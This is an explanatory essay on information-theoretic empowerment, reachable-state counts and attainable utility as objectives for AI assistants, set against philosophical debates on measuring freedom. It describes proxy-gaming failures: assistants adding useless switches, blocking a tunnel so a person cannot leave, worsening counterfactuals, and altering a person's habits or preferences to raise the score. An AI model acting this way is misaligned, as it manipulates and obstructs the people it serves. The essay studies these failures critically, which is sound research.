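# How measures of human empowerment, option value and power can be maximized without giving people anything that matters

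## Three ways to measure what a person is able to do

Measures of human empowerment put a number on what a person is able to do. Empowerment measures how strongly their actions can shape what happens next, reachability measures how many different situations they could bring about, and attainable utility or power measures how well they could pursue the goals they might turn out to have. Artificial intelligence researchers have proposed using these measures as objectives for AI systems. A system with such an objective would act to keep the number high for the people around it, without needing an account of what they value. The measures are closely related to option value, which in economics is the expected gain from waiting to choose until one knows one's preferences or the facts.

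A person's score may rise even when the only options they gain are trivial, random, unintelligible or never used.

### Why protect options instead of learning values

The more obvious plan is to find out what people want and have the AI system pursue that, but a small mistake in the description can do great harm. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied a world with finitely many states, in which training guarantees that the system's ratings differ from human ratings on at most a fixed fraction of states. If people rate no state as perfect and the guarantee allows even one disagreement, some set of ratings satisfies the guarantee but drives human value to its minimum under unlimited optimization. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and so four settings. The system agrees with its designers about three of them but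 gives its top rating to the fourth, in which two trains collide. The theorem proves that the guarantee permits such a system, but does not give the probability that training would produce one.

Even a correct description of what a person wants goes out of date as their preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines which of a person's successive preferences a system should serve, and finds that common training practices, including those for recommender systems, most closely resemble objectives that reward a system for influencing its users' preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the manageable case, in which a person gradually learns what they wanted all along, from drift, deliberate change and transformation, in which there are no fixed preferences to learn. Serving whatever the person prefers now does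 not solve the problem, because a system that does so may shift or manipulate those preferences.

Options seem to avoid both difficulties because they help with so many aims. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, gave the examples of money for a person, social status for a chimpanzee, and the number of available moves in Othello. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, applied the idea to a factory robot whose instructions may be wrong. Spilled paint or a broken machine interferes with many objectives, probably including the correct one, which nobody has yet written down. In small simulated worlds, they penalized the robot for changing its own ability to pursue randomly generated goals, and five such goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

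Some authors base a whole approach to safety on this. The essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues that nearly all long-term goals converge on empowerment, and concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, are more guarded. Their working hypothesis is that an objective that doesn't depend on people's actual goals could make AI systems both safe and useful. Their system would still need to know how people behave when they have a given goal and how the world responds, but it would form no belief about which goal a person has.

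Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) also applied the idea outside grid-world experiments. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

### A person, a door and an assistant

In a simple example, a person stands in cell 2 of a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4, with a door between cells 2 and 3. An assistant stands elsewhere, at a switch that controls the door and is out of the person's reach. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses a similar but larger world, in which the door stays open only while the assistant stands on the switch.

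At each step the person can move left, move right or stay. These are the three actions. Walking into a wall or a shut door leaves the person in the same cell. A state describes the situation at one moment, and here it is the number of the person's cell. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Every transition probability in the corridor is 0 or 1 when the floor is dry, but on a slippery floor "move left" might succeed nine times in ten. The horizon is the number of future steps a measure covers, and two are enough here.

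### Mutual information and empowerment

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. For a variable Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

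Suppose a person at a fork tries to go left or right with equal probability, but the ground is slippery, so they end up on the intended path only nine times in ten. If we don't know which way they tried to go, the path they end up on is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the action reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits. The mutual information between action and outcome is the difference, 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit on dry ground, and zero on ground so slippery that either action leads to each path half the time.

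The figure also depends on the person's habits. If they try to go left nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.21 bits, and if they always try to go left it is zero, because an action that never varies carries no information. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution over the actions could give. At the slippery fork it is 0.53 bits, whatever the person usually does.

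Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as exactly this quantity. They treated a sequence of n actions as a signal that an agent sends and the reading of the agent's own sensor n steps later as the signal it receives:

empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over all distributions of the action sequence Aⁿ.

Many later authors replace the sensor reading with the state of the world. Either way, empowerment measures potential influence, meaning the most information a person's possible actions could carry into a later state. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot should choose actions that keep a human's empowerment high, partly because nobody has a technical definition of "harm" to give it. In one of their simulations, a laser is in a person's way and the robot can block the beam with its body. The person's empowerment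 is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot maximizing it will stand there without needing a rule about lasers.

When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment can be calculated by counting the distinct outcomes an agent can reach. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv placed an agent on an infinite grid where it can step in four directions or wait. Its empowerment over n steps is log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach. Five steps give 61 cells, or 5.93 bits. They then added a box that the agent could push. If the sensor registered the box's position, empowerment beside the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits. If the sensor registered only the agent's own position, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. The box and the physics were the same in both cases, but the state description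 differed. This description, which a designer has to choose, specifies which variables distinguish one situation from another and how finely each is measured.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines effective empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and future states under the person's actual behaviour, rather than the maximum over all possible behaviour. This choice is largely practical, because an assistant can watch what people do but has no samples of everything they might have done. The future state lies a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely, and the measure sums the information over time with a discount. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed horizon instead.

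The substitution changes the meaning, though. Yang and colleagues illustrate effective empowerment with two people locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key, and say that the key counts even if its holder chooses not to leave. That is true of the maximum, but under the formula for actual behaviour, the key adds nothing if its holder is certain never to use it.

### Reachable states and attainable utility

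The reachable-state count is the number of distinct states a person could bring about within the horizon, often expressed as a logarithm. Franzmeyer and colleagues call their version discrete choice. It includes every state that the person's behaviour leads to with a probability above zero, so a very unlikely state counts as much as a certain one. They also use the entropy of the person's future state, which takes the probabilities into account and cannot exceed the logarithm of the count. In a world without chance, this entropy equals the mutual information between the person's actions and their future state. In a world with chance, it is larger by the amount of variation that the person's actions do not explain. Both measures are useful because an assistant can estimate them by observation, without a simulator or knowledge of the person's available actions.

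Attainable utility is how well someone could do by a given utility function if they pursued it from their current state. Each utility function yields one number, so a general measure of ability has to add or average over a goal set, which is a list of possible goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) average the best attainable value over a probability distribution of reward functions, leaving out the reward for the agent's current state. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end scores 1/2, the expected value of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states scores 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws, and one that can settle in any of n states scores n/(n + 1). These scores depend on the distribution. If the only reward function is one that rewards being in the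 dead end, the dead end has the greatest power. Turner and co-authors apply the idea to the machine's own abilities, both in this paper and in *Conservative Agency*, while Heitzig and Potham apply it to people's. Their measure adds up how reliably a person can attain each goal in the goal set and takes the base-2 logarithm of the total, so someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

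We can now apply all three families of measures to the corridor. The person starts in cell 2 on a dry floor, the horizon is two steps, and attainable utility depends only on the final cell.

| Measure | Door shut | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Effective empowerment, person choosing each action at random | 0.99 bits | 1.89 bits |
| Effective empowerment, person who always walks left | 0 bits | 0 bits |
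| Reachable-state count | 2 (1 bit) | 4 (2 bits) |
| Attainable utility for the single goal "be in cell 4" | 0 | 1 |
| Attainable utility averaged over random goals | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Every row except the one for the person of fixed habits favours the open door, as it should. But only the row for a named goal depends on what is in cells 3 and 4, which could hold the way out of the building or two more metres of empty corridor. The other rows satisfy label-neutrality, the requirement that a score depend on how many outcomes or goals are attainable and how reliably, but not on which ones. Heitzig and Potham adopt this requirement as an axiom, and Klyubin and colleagues listed empowerment's independence from the "meaning" of actions or states among its merits. Label-neutrality lets an assistant do without a theory of human values. It also troubled people early on. *Penalizing side effects using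 stepwise relative reachability* (2018) concedes that we often care far more about reaching some states than others, and theorists of freedom of choice have theorems on what follows from merely counting alternatives.

### Degenerate optima

Suppose the assistant can make only one change. It can open the door, or it can leave the door shut and put a lamp in cell 2 that the person can switch to any of three settings in one action. If the state description includes the lamp, the person behind the shut door can bring about six states in two steps, because they can be in either of two cells with the lamp at any of three settings. The lamp then scores higher than the open door on empowerment (2.58 bits against 2), reachable states (six against four) and average attainable utility (0.86 against 0.80), so an assistant that maximizes any of these installs the lamp. An assistant that maximizes effective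 empowerment does not, but only if the person leaves the lamp alone.

If nobody cares about the lamp, the result is a degenerate optimum, a situation that maximizes a measure but lacks what the measure was meant to represent. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to diverge from its target once someone optimizes it.

Estimation error and bad training can cause failures that look the same from outside. In large worlds nobody can compute these quantities exactly, so researchers approximate them; *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), for instance, uses text records of what the agents did. An estimate may be high when the true value is low, in which case more data or a better estimator will help. A badly trained assistant that never discovered the switch would leave the door shut and score poorly on its own objective, which further training could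 fix. In the lamp example, the calculation is exact and the assistant has made the best choice available under its objective, so better estimates and more training would only make it choose the lamp more reliably.

Degenerate optima come in several kinds:

- Idle options are alternatives that the measure counts and that nobody has reason to care about. Klyubin and colleagues described one at the outset: if a creature in total darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes register, evolution towards higher empowerment will keep the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is of any use.
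- Noisy options are outcomes that vary by chance. A count of possible end states goes up even though the person decides nothing.
- Incomprehensible options lead reliably to different outcomes, but the person cannot tell which action leads where. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* mentions the strings of characters that anyone could type today and that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, if only they could work out which strings. Hypersensitivity, in which very small differences in action produce large differences in outcome, could fill a whole world with options of this kind.
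- Unused options are open and understood, and the person never takes them. The measure can stay high for a lifetime in which nothing comes of it.
- Harm can hide in counterfactuals. Where a score compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, an assistant can improve the comparison by making the alternative worse.
- Changes to the person can raise the score as well as changes to the world. Someone who always walks left has an effective empowerment of zero in the corridor, door open or shut. An assistant that opened the door and got them to wander at random would bring the figure to 1.89 bits.

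## Why counting alternatives does not measure freedom

Economists and philosophers argued about how to measure what a person is able to do long before anyone proposed that a machine should maximize it. Welfare economists usually judge someone's situation only by what they end up with. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. On the usual view, as long as she becomes an engineer, it makes no difference whether engineering was the only career open to her or one of many attractive ones. Anyone who thinks it does make a difference needs a way to compare the sets of options people choose from, which economists call opportunity sets or menus.

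The simplest way to measure freedom is to count the options. Empowerment, the reachable-state count and attainable utility averaged over random goals in effect ranked the situations in the corridor this way.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that counting alternatives follows from three assumptions that look reasonable individually. The assumptions concern the relation "offers at least as much freedom as", which they assume is transitive.

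- Indifference between one-item menus: {x} and {y} offer the same freedom, whatever x and y are. A person with only one option has no choice to make.
- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} offers more freedom than {x}, whatever the extra item y is.
- Independence: if item z is in neither menu A nor menu B, then A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when A with z added offers at least as much as B with z added.

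The proof below uses the example of a traveller who might have any of four options: a train, a blue bus, a red bus and a bicycle. The symbol ~ means "offers the same freedom as" and ≻ means "offers more freedom than".

1. All two-item menus tie. By the first axiom, {train} ~ {red bus}. Adding the blue bus to both sides gives {train, blue bus} ~ {red bus, blue bus}. In the same way, {blue bus} ~ {bicycle}, and adding the red bus gives {red bus, blue bus} ~ {red bus, bicycle}. By transitivity, {train, blue bus} ~ {red bus, bicycle}, although these two menus have no item in common.
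2. Every two-item menu beats every one-item menu. Strict monotonicity gives {train, blue bus} ≻ {train}, and all one-item menus tie with {train}.
3. Every three-item menu beats every two-item menu. Adding the red bus to both sides of {train, blue bus} ≻ {train} gives {train, blue bus, red bus} ≻ {train, red bus}, and all two-item menus tie.
4. All three-item menus tie. From {train} ~ {bicycle}, adding the blue bus and then the red bus gives {train, blue bus, red bus} ~ {bicycle, blue bus, red bus}. Any three-item menu can become any other by swaps of this kind.

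The same steps work for longer menus, so every comparison depends only on the number of items. Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" and did not intend the result as a defence of it. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject at least one of the axioms.

Relaxing the axioms slightly does not help much. Foster replaces strict monotonicity with the weaker requirement that an extra option never reduces freedom. Only two rankings then remain, counting and a trivial ranking on which all menus offer the same freedom. Independence can be weakened as well, so that a menu offering at least as much freedom as another must still do so when the same option is added to both, but not necessarily when a shared option is removed. This admits only rankings that count up to some fixed number and ignore any further options. A person with ten options might then be no freer than a person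 with three, whatever those three are. Foster concludes that the first axiom, indifference between one-option menus, is chiefly responsible for the result.

### Buses, rotten apples and traffic lights

Near-duplicates are the best-known difficulty. Suppose a train, a red bus and a blue bus all go to the same place, and the traveller likes them equally. A choice between the train and the blue bus seems to offer more freedom than a choice between the two buses, but step 1 of the proof implies that both choices offer the same amount. Pattanaik and Xu raised a version of this case themselves, with a train and two cars of different colours.

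Giving up strict monotonicity alone makes things worse, even though it's doubtful that a second colour of bus adds anything. If the red bus adds nothing to the blue bus, then {red bus, blue bus} ~ {blue bus}. Step 1 showed that {train, blue bus} ~ {red bus, blue bus}, so the train adds nothing to the blue bus either.

Independence is the axiom that should be rejected, because how much the blue bus adds depends on what is already on the menu. It adds a good deal to a train and almost nothing to a red bus. This example also casts doubt on Foster's diagnosis, because it contradicts the half of independence that Foster regards as fundamental to the notion of freedom, the half about adding a common item to two menus. The first axiom is not at fault here, because a traveller who likes the train and the red bus equally has no reason to think that either one alone offers more freedom.

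Menus of terrible items are a problem for the first axiom. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) mentions the standard example, in which a menu containing only a rotten apple ranks equal to a menu containing only a good one. With strict monotonicity added, a menu of two rotten apples ranks above a menu of one good apple. Strict monotonicity also implies that someone who has a good apple becomes freer when a rotten one is put beside it, which assumes that the person will never pick up the wrong apple. As Foster notes, the economist Walter Bossert objected in 2000 that the whole framework presumes people fully control which option they end up with.

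The first axiom does have strong defenders. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, considers it close to certain that two people with no choice are equally unfree, and holds that the quality of options affects how valuable a person's freedom is, not how much of it they have. Someone who agrees can accept that the rotten apple is worse to be stuck with and still say that the two menus offer equal freedom. But on this view, "more freedom" no longer means "better off in respect of freedom", which is presumably what anyone promoting freedom wants people to be.

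The third example compares whole countries. Isaiah Berlin wrote in 1958 that there were valid reasons for calling the average Swede a good deal freer than the average citizen of Spain or Albania, a passage quoted in European Liberal Forum's *Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023). The philosopher Charles Taylor later asked whether counting restrictions could support such a judgement. *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979) compares Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but probably had far fewer traffic lights per head. Only a minority of Londoners worship in public, mostly once a week, but nearly all of them have to stop at traffic lights every day. Traffic lights therefore restrict more acts than a ban on public worship would, and by that count Albania is the freer country.

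A defender of counting could reply that Taylor has picked out two restrictions among thousands. The Albanian state also closed its borders and imprisoned its critics, so a full count might well favour Britain. And a traffic light only delays the driver. But if two countries differed only in their number of traffic lights and in whether they banned worship, most people would still say that the one with the ban was less free, without counting the traffic lights. Taylor explains that freedom matters to us because we have purposes, some of which are far more important than others.

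Like the rotten apple, Taylor's traffic lights count against the first axiom, which treats being free only to worship as equal to being free only to drive through a junction without stopping. Dropping that axiom, keeping independence, and weighting each option by its importance would solve the problem of the traffic lights but not that of the buses, because if the three vehicles have equal weights, the train and the blue bus together weigh as much as the two buses.

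### Sen's objection

The economist Amartya Sen rejected counting in a reply published in the same journal volume as the theorem. He wrote that it is "absurd to dissociate the extent of our freedom from our preferences over the alternatives" (quoted in Garnett, *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*). Sen's own approach describes a person's situation by their capabilities, meaning their real freedoms to be and do things that they value and have reason to value. On this view the first axiom is wrong, because the difference between being able only to worship and being able only to cross a junction is a difference in freedom, and no later adjustment for quality is needed to explain it.

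Sen held that unchosen alternatives contribute to freedom, provided a person could have reason to choose them. He rejected the standard economic rule that only the best option matters, under which Jill's other careers are worth nothing once engineering is available. But a long list of jobs she would accept only if desperate would add almost nothing to her freedom.

A survey by Ferreira and colleagues provides some evidence on whether people share Sen's reaction. 4,902 people in ten countries each compared 15 pairs of menus in the context of choosing a hospital. For each pair, they said which menu offered more freedom of choice, which had the best single option, and which was better overall. When judging freedom, a large majority answered as if they were following a rule based on menu size. When judging which menu was better overall, they used a wide variety of rules, most of which took the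 quality of the options into account. More than 80% preferred a freer menu at least once even though it offered no better option, and they did so in 48% of the cases where this was possible.

So separating freedom from preference is not absurd as a matter of ordinary usage. But the survey gives less support to the three axioms than its title suggests. The size-based family includes a rule that counts only dissimilar options, and that rule violates strict monotonicity and independence. Most people also do not judge by size alone which menu they would rather have, and that question is more relevant for anyone who proposes to enlarge people's menus for their benefit.

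### Carter's reply: value apart from any particular option

The most developed reply to Taylor and Sen is *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) by the political philosopher Ian Carter. Carter's opponents include Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka, who hold that freedom as such has no value and that we care only about particular freedoms, such as freedom of speech. Carter answers that freedom also has non-specific value, meaning that we have reasons to want it that are not reasons to want the freedom to do any particular thing. Similarly, money is only a means, but people can sensibly want more of it before they know what they will buy.

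Cote sets out four arguments that Carter gives for this. A prisoner who is suddenly released is overjoyed to be free, without necessarily having any particular action in mind. Our aims change, often in ways we can't predict, so it is useful to have options even when we can't yet say what we would use them for. A liberal state is supposed to stay neutral between different ideas of a good life, which is difficult if it must judge which options are worth having. And people cannot shape their own lives without the freedom to take risks, stick to principles, make sacrifices and admit mistakes, all of which can involve almost any kind of action.

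None of these arguments requires freedom to be valuable in itself. That claim is controversial, and Gustafsson (2020) disputes it in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*.

Carter also argues that Taylor's approach defeats its own purpose. If an option adds to a person's freedom only because it is important, then its importance is already a reason to provide it, and the total amount of freedom gives no further reason. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom*, Carter adds that the approach is inconsistent, because it lets worth determine how much freedom we have in total, though nobody thinks we are unfree to perform an action just because it is worthless. Garnett makes the point with bags of apples, since one bag can hold better apples than another without holding more of them.

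I think this argument succeeds against the claim that only particular freedoms matter, but it does not show that particular freedoms are equally important. Matthew Kramer, who shares Carter's belief in non-specific value, takes a similar view. In a passage that Garnett quotes, Kramer says that people sometimes misjudge the significance of a freedom but very often judge it correctly. Unlike Carter, Kramer therefore allows judgements of importance to affect the overall measure.

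### How Carter and Kramer measure overall freedom

Both start from a formula by the philosopher Hillel Steiner. Let F be the number of actions a person is free to perform and U the number that other people prevent. Steiner's measure is

F / (F + U).

Suppose we score a person's freedom as F / (F + U), where F is the number of actions they are free to perform and U is the number they are prevented from performing. Someone who is free to perform 60 actions and prevented from performing 40 scores 0.6. But anyone who isn't prevented from doing anything scores 1, whether they can perform 10 actions or 100. Kramer squares the numerator, which gives F² / (F + U), so those two people score 10 and 100. As Cote points out, the exponent is arbitrary, and many other formulas also rise with F and fall with U.

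Carter keeps Steiner's ratio but weights each action by the region of space and time taken up by the bodily movement and its foreseeable consequences. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another cannot, the first person's clap counts for more. Events that two possible actions would both bring about count only once. Nobody could carry out this calculation, so Carter suggests approximations, such as the market value of a person's property and skills.

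The 1990 theorem does not apply to Carter's measure, because the measure violates indifference between one-item menus. A single action with large physical effects counts for more than a single action with small ones. This fits the distinction that *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice* (Carter, 2004) defends between freedom and freedom of choice. Someone with one option has no freedom of choice but may still have some freedom. However, the measure gains neutrality but loses relevance, because physical extent, which is much greater for an avalanche than for a prayer, has no particular connection with what people care about.

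### What counts as one option

Any measure that counts options has to settle where one option ends and the next begins. Berlin doubted that this was possible, because possibilities of action are not separate objects like apples. The philosopher Onora O'Neill pointed out that the liberty to seek public office or to form a family can be divided into as many smaller liberties as one likes, so any list of liberties can be made as long as any other by describing its items in more detail.

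*Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty* (Garnett, 2007) shows that the problem remains if we give up on overall freedom and instead protect a short list of important liberties, as John Rawls did, because it arises again for each liberty on the list. A group that may meet only for five minutes a year on a mountain top is free to assemble, but it does not have freedom of assembly. To have that, it must be free to meet at enough times and in enough places, and deciding what is enough requires some way of counting.

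The first of three separate difficulties, raised by O'Neill, is that actions can be subdivided without end. Carter responds by dividing space and time into a grid of small cells, but nothing in the theory determines how small the cells should be. Carter says that smaller cells give a more accurate result, but Garnett asks what the result is supposed to be accurate to. If there is no true number of options, a finer grid cannot bring us closer to it.

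The second difficulty is that one action has many descriptions. With a single kick, a footballer can score a penalty, score a goal, win the match and relieve the fans. Carter treats different descriptions of the same movement as the same liberty. Garnett replies with an example of a prisoner whose cell has a combination lock. The prisoner is free to press any sequence of seven digits, including the right one, and pressing the right digits is the same action as opening the lock. On Carter's account, the prisoner must then be free to open the lock, even though they don't know how.

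The third difficulty is that the consequences of actions go on indefinitely. Carter counts only those that the person could foresee. Garnett agrees with this rule but says that Carter cannot consistently use it, because elsewhere in Carter's theory ignorance alone does not make anyone unfree.

Garnett's own proposal deals with all three at once by counting a person as free to do whatever they would succeed in doing if they tried. Nobody can move an arm along a path specified down to the last particle, so a person's skill determines how finely to divide their actions. The prisoner would fail if they tried to open the lock, so that option does not count. But the proposal also implies that clumsiness and ignorance reduce a person's freedom even when nobody else is to blame for them, which many philosophers of liberty refuse to accept.

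This rules out options that people cannot understand or control, but it does not rule out trivial ones, and Garnett does not claim that it does. If someone can reliably set a dimmer switch to any of a hundred levels, the proposal counts a hundred options. The choice of state description causes the same problem, since a designer creates those options by recording the dimmer's position to the nearest percent.

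### Do the duplicates go away?

Carter's rule against counting the same events twice is also meant to handle duplicates. His example is a shop that sells 21 brands of washing powder instead of seven. The first brand makes it possible to wash clothes. If a second brand works identically, it adds only the possibility of taking a different box off the shelf. The measure therefore correctly counts it as a tiny increase in freedom, without requiring any judgement about what matters in a washing powder.

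Kramer found a flaw in this. Carter's theory counts combinations of actions that a person could perform together, rather than single actions. Washing clothes is part of one combination that includes buying Persil and another that includes buying Daz, so it is counted twice after all. Garnett reports that Carter conceded the point in 2004 and attributed the problem to the formula.

A better formula would not be enough, because physical overlap is a poor measure of similarity. Cote describes an Italian city in which every affordable restaurant serves pizza or pasta. The restaurants are in different buildings, with different chairs and cutlery, so eating in one overlaps little physically with eating in another, yet the diner has hardly any variety. Conversely, watching a film, marking essays and playing chess on a computer are very different activities, but the person sits in the same chair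 for all of them and the physical events are much alike. The buses can raise the same problem as the restaurants. If the red bus leaves ten minutes after the blue one, the two journeys cover the same road at different times, so they overlap little in space and time, and Carter's measure could count the second bus as a substantial addition.

A deeper problem is that most reasons for believing in non-specific value are reasons for wanting variety. If I might be wrong that the blue bus suits me best, having the train as an option protects me against that mistake much better than having the red bus does. Garnett imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers couples a large choice of fonts for the licence. Citizens whose idea of a good life is different gain nothing from these many options. A count of marriage options would favour this state, even though Carter's argument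 from changing aims would count against it.

Garnett still wants to keep some role for sheer number, alongside variety and importance, because judgements of variety are not neutral either. The philosopher Lawrence Crocker observed that someone who can be a pitcher or a poet is freer than someone who can be a pitcher or a shortstop, another position in baseball. But if we sorted these options by first letter, the pitcher would belong with the poet. We group the pitcher with the shortstop because of what people look for in a career, just as a passenger treats the two buses as one option because their colour makes no difference to getting to work.

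## Counting reachable states: idle switches, noise and mirrors

Carter divided space and time into cells to settle where one option ends and the next begins. A designer who wants an AI system to count options settles the same question by writing a state description, because two outcomes count as two options only if they differ in the description. The score then depends on that description and on whether the measure separates what a person brings about from what merely happens around them.

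### Three measures of choice

Franzmeyer and colleagues call the agent who receives help the leader, and assume that the leader follows some fixed pattern of behaviour. They use three measures of the leader's choice. Discrete choice counts the states the leader might be in n steps from now. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state at that point. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which equals one-step entropic choice if each action leads with certainty to a different state.

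In a deterministic world, the logarithm of discrete choice equals empowerment, provided the leader has at least a small chance of taking each action. Entropic choice depends on the leader's actual habits, so it equals effective empowerment instead.

The count gives sensible answers in easy cases. Klyubin and colleagues computed five-step empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze and got values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which means an agent can reach 11 cells in five steps from the worst cell and 46 from the best.

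### The door and the tunnel

Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained a simulated leader to fetch an apple, then froze its behaviour and trained an assistant rewarded only for how much choice the leader had. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and two discount factors, 0.1 and 0.7, which set how much weight the assistant gives to the choice the leader will have later.

In one world, the apple is behind a door that stays open only while the assistant stands on a distant switch. The assistant went to the switch and stayed there when it had longer horizons and the higher discount factor. With short horizons and the lower factor, it did nothing useful, and the leader never reached the apple.

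In the other world, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a tunnel, so the leader only needs the assistant to keep out of the way. With the higher discount factor, the assistant did so when the horizon was long, but when it was short, the assistant stood in the mouth of the tunnel and kept the leader out. A cell in a tunnel has few neighbours, so a leader who goes in can reach fewer states over the next few steps. Blocking the tunnel therefore kept the leader's score from falling, even though it kept the leader from the apple, the only thing it wanted.

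Franzmeyer and colleagues treat this as a matter of choosing suitable settings, which is correct for their grid. The leader can get from any position to any other within twelve steps, so it has as many reachable states inside the tunnel as outside, and blocking the entrance could only remove some. This works because the leader can walk back out. If the tunnel were one-way, like a vow or a permanent move abroad, entering it would lower the count at every horizon, and the assistant would have the same reason to block the entrance.

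If the horizon is too long, empowerment also stops distinguishing good positions from bad ones. In *Empowerment — An Introduction* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that an agent with 100 steps can reach every cell of the ten-by-ten maze from every other. Its empowerment is then log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands.

The measures did well in the other tests. In a foraging game where two agents must cooperate to collect apples, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with one that moved at random. An assistant trained on immediate choice helped the leader about as much as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, assistants trained on immediate choice protected the leader better than those trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because they got feedback at every step instead of only when someone caught the leader.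 The assistant had no way in either game to create choices that were useless to the leader.

### Twenty switches

Suppose a prisoner's cell has a panel of twenty on–off switches, wired to nothing. If the state description includes the switches, and the horizon is long enough to set them all, the prisoner can bring about 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different states, which is 20 bits of empowerment. A free person who has no such panel but can choose among 1,048,576 different lives, with different work, homes and friends, has the same reachable-state count and the same empowerment. With a twenty-first switch, the prisoner would score higher than the free person on both measures.

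The switches can compensate for the missing lives because logarithmic counts add up across independent parts of the world. If a person can put one part into any of N₁ states and another part into any of N₂, they can reach N₁ × N₂ combinations, and

log₂(N₁ × N₂) = log₂ N₁ + log₂ N₂.

Each switch adds one bit, whatever else the person can do. Giving the free person the same panel would raise their score to 40 bits, so by this measure the panel is worth as much to them as their million lives. Dropping the logarithm does not help, since the raw count ranks the situations in the same order.

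An assistant that could both unlock the cell and install the panel would do both, and the prisoner would have little reason to complain. The problem arises when limited time, money or materials force the assistant to choose. Installing switches takes much less effort than making a million worthwhile lives available to the prisoner, so an assistant that maximizes bits per unit of effort has good reason to keep adding switches.

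*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves a general version of this result. A robot can choose between two policies. The first gives the person a board of working switches but blocks every route to their possible goals. The second opens the routes but freezes the switches. The worked example has seven switches, four possible goals and three steps. Under the first policy, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Under the second, the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher under the first policy, even though the person cannot reach any goal. The gap grows without limit as switches or steps are added.

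They count whole histories, including the order of events, but the result doesn't depend on that. If only the final state is counted, the board still offers 64 outcomes against five, or 6 bits against 2.32.

Franzmeyer and colleagues defend counting reachable states by appealing to Turner and co-authors' work on power-seeking. Roughly, one action is better than another for most reward functions if it leaves open a copy of everything the other does, plus more. But "most" here means most of the reward functions that can be defined on the state description. If the description includes the switches, a goal such as having switch 14 up and switch 15 down counts as much as a goal about where to live. So the theorem does not show that more states are better for the goals people actually have.

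Counting reachable states measures what people can achieve more accurately when no option is idle. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was something the person might want. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with how reliably the person attains their goals. The two rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so empowerment was a fair guide, though far from perfect. The researchers add that idle options could reduce the correlation to zero.

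### The same cell, described more finely

Even without the switches, a finer state description can raise the prisoner's score. Suppose the prisoner can move a chair around a cell of two metres by three. If the description divides the floor into half-metre squares, the chair can be in 24 places, which is 4.6 bits. If it records the chair's position to the nearest millimetre, there are about six million places, or 22.5 bits, and the prisoner scores higher than the free person with a million possible lives. Each halving of the grid spacing adds two bits, although nothing in the cell has changed.

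The free person has chairs too, and would score higher than the prisoner if both situations were described in equal detail. But the assistant chooses between changes, and the description determines how much each change is worth. On the millimetre grid, giving the prisoner a chair counts as a larger improvement than offering them a million lives.

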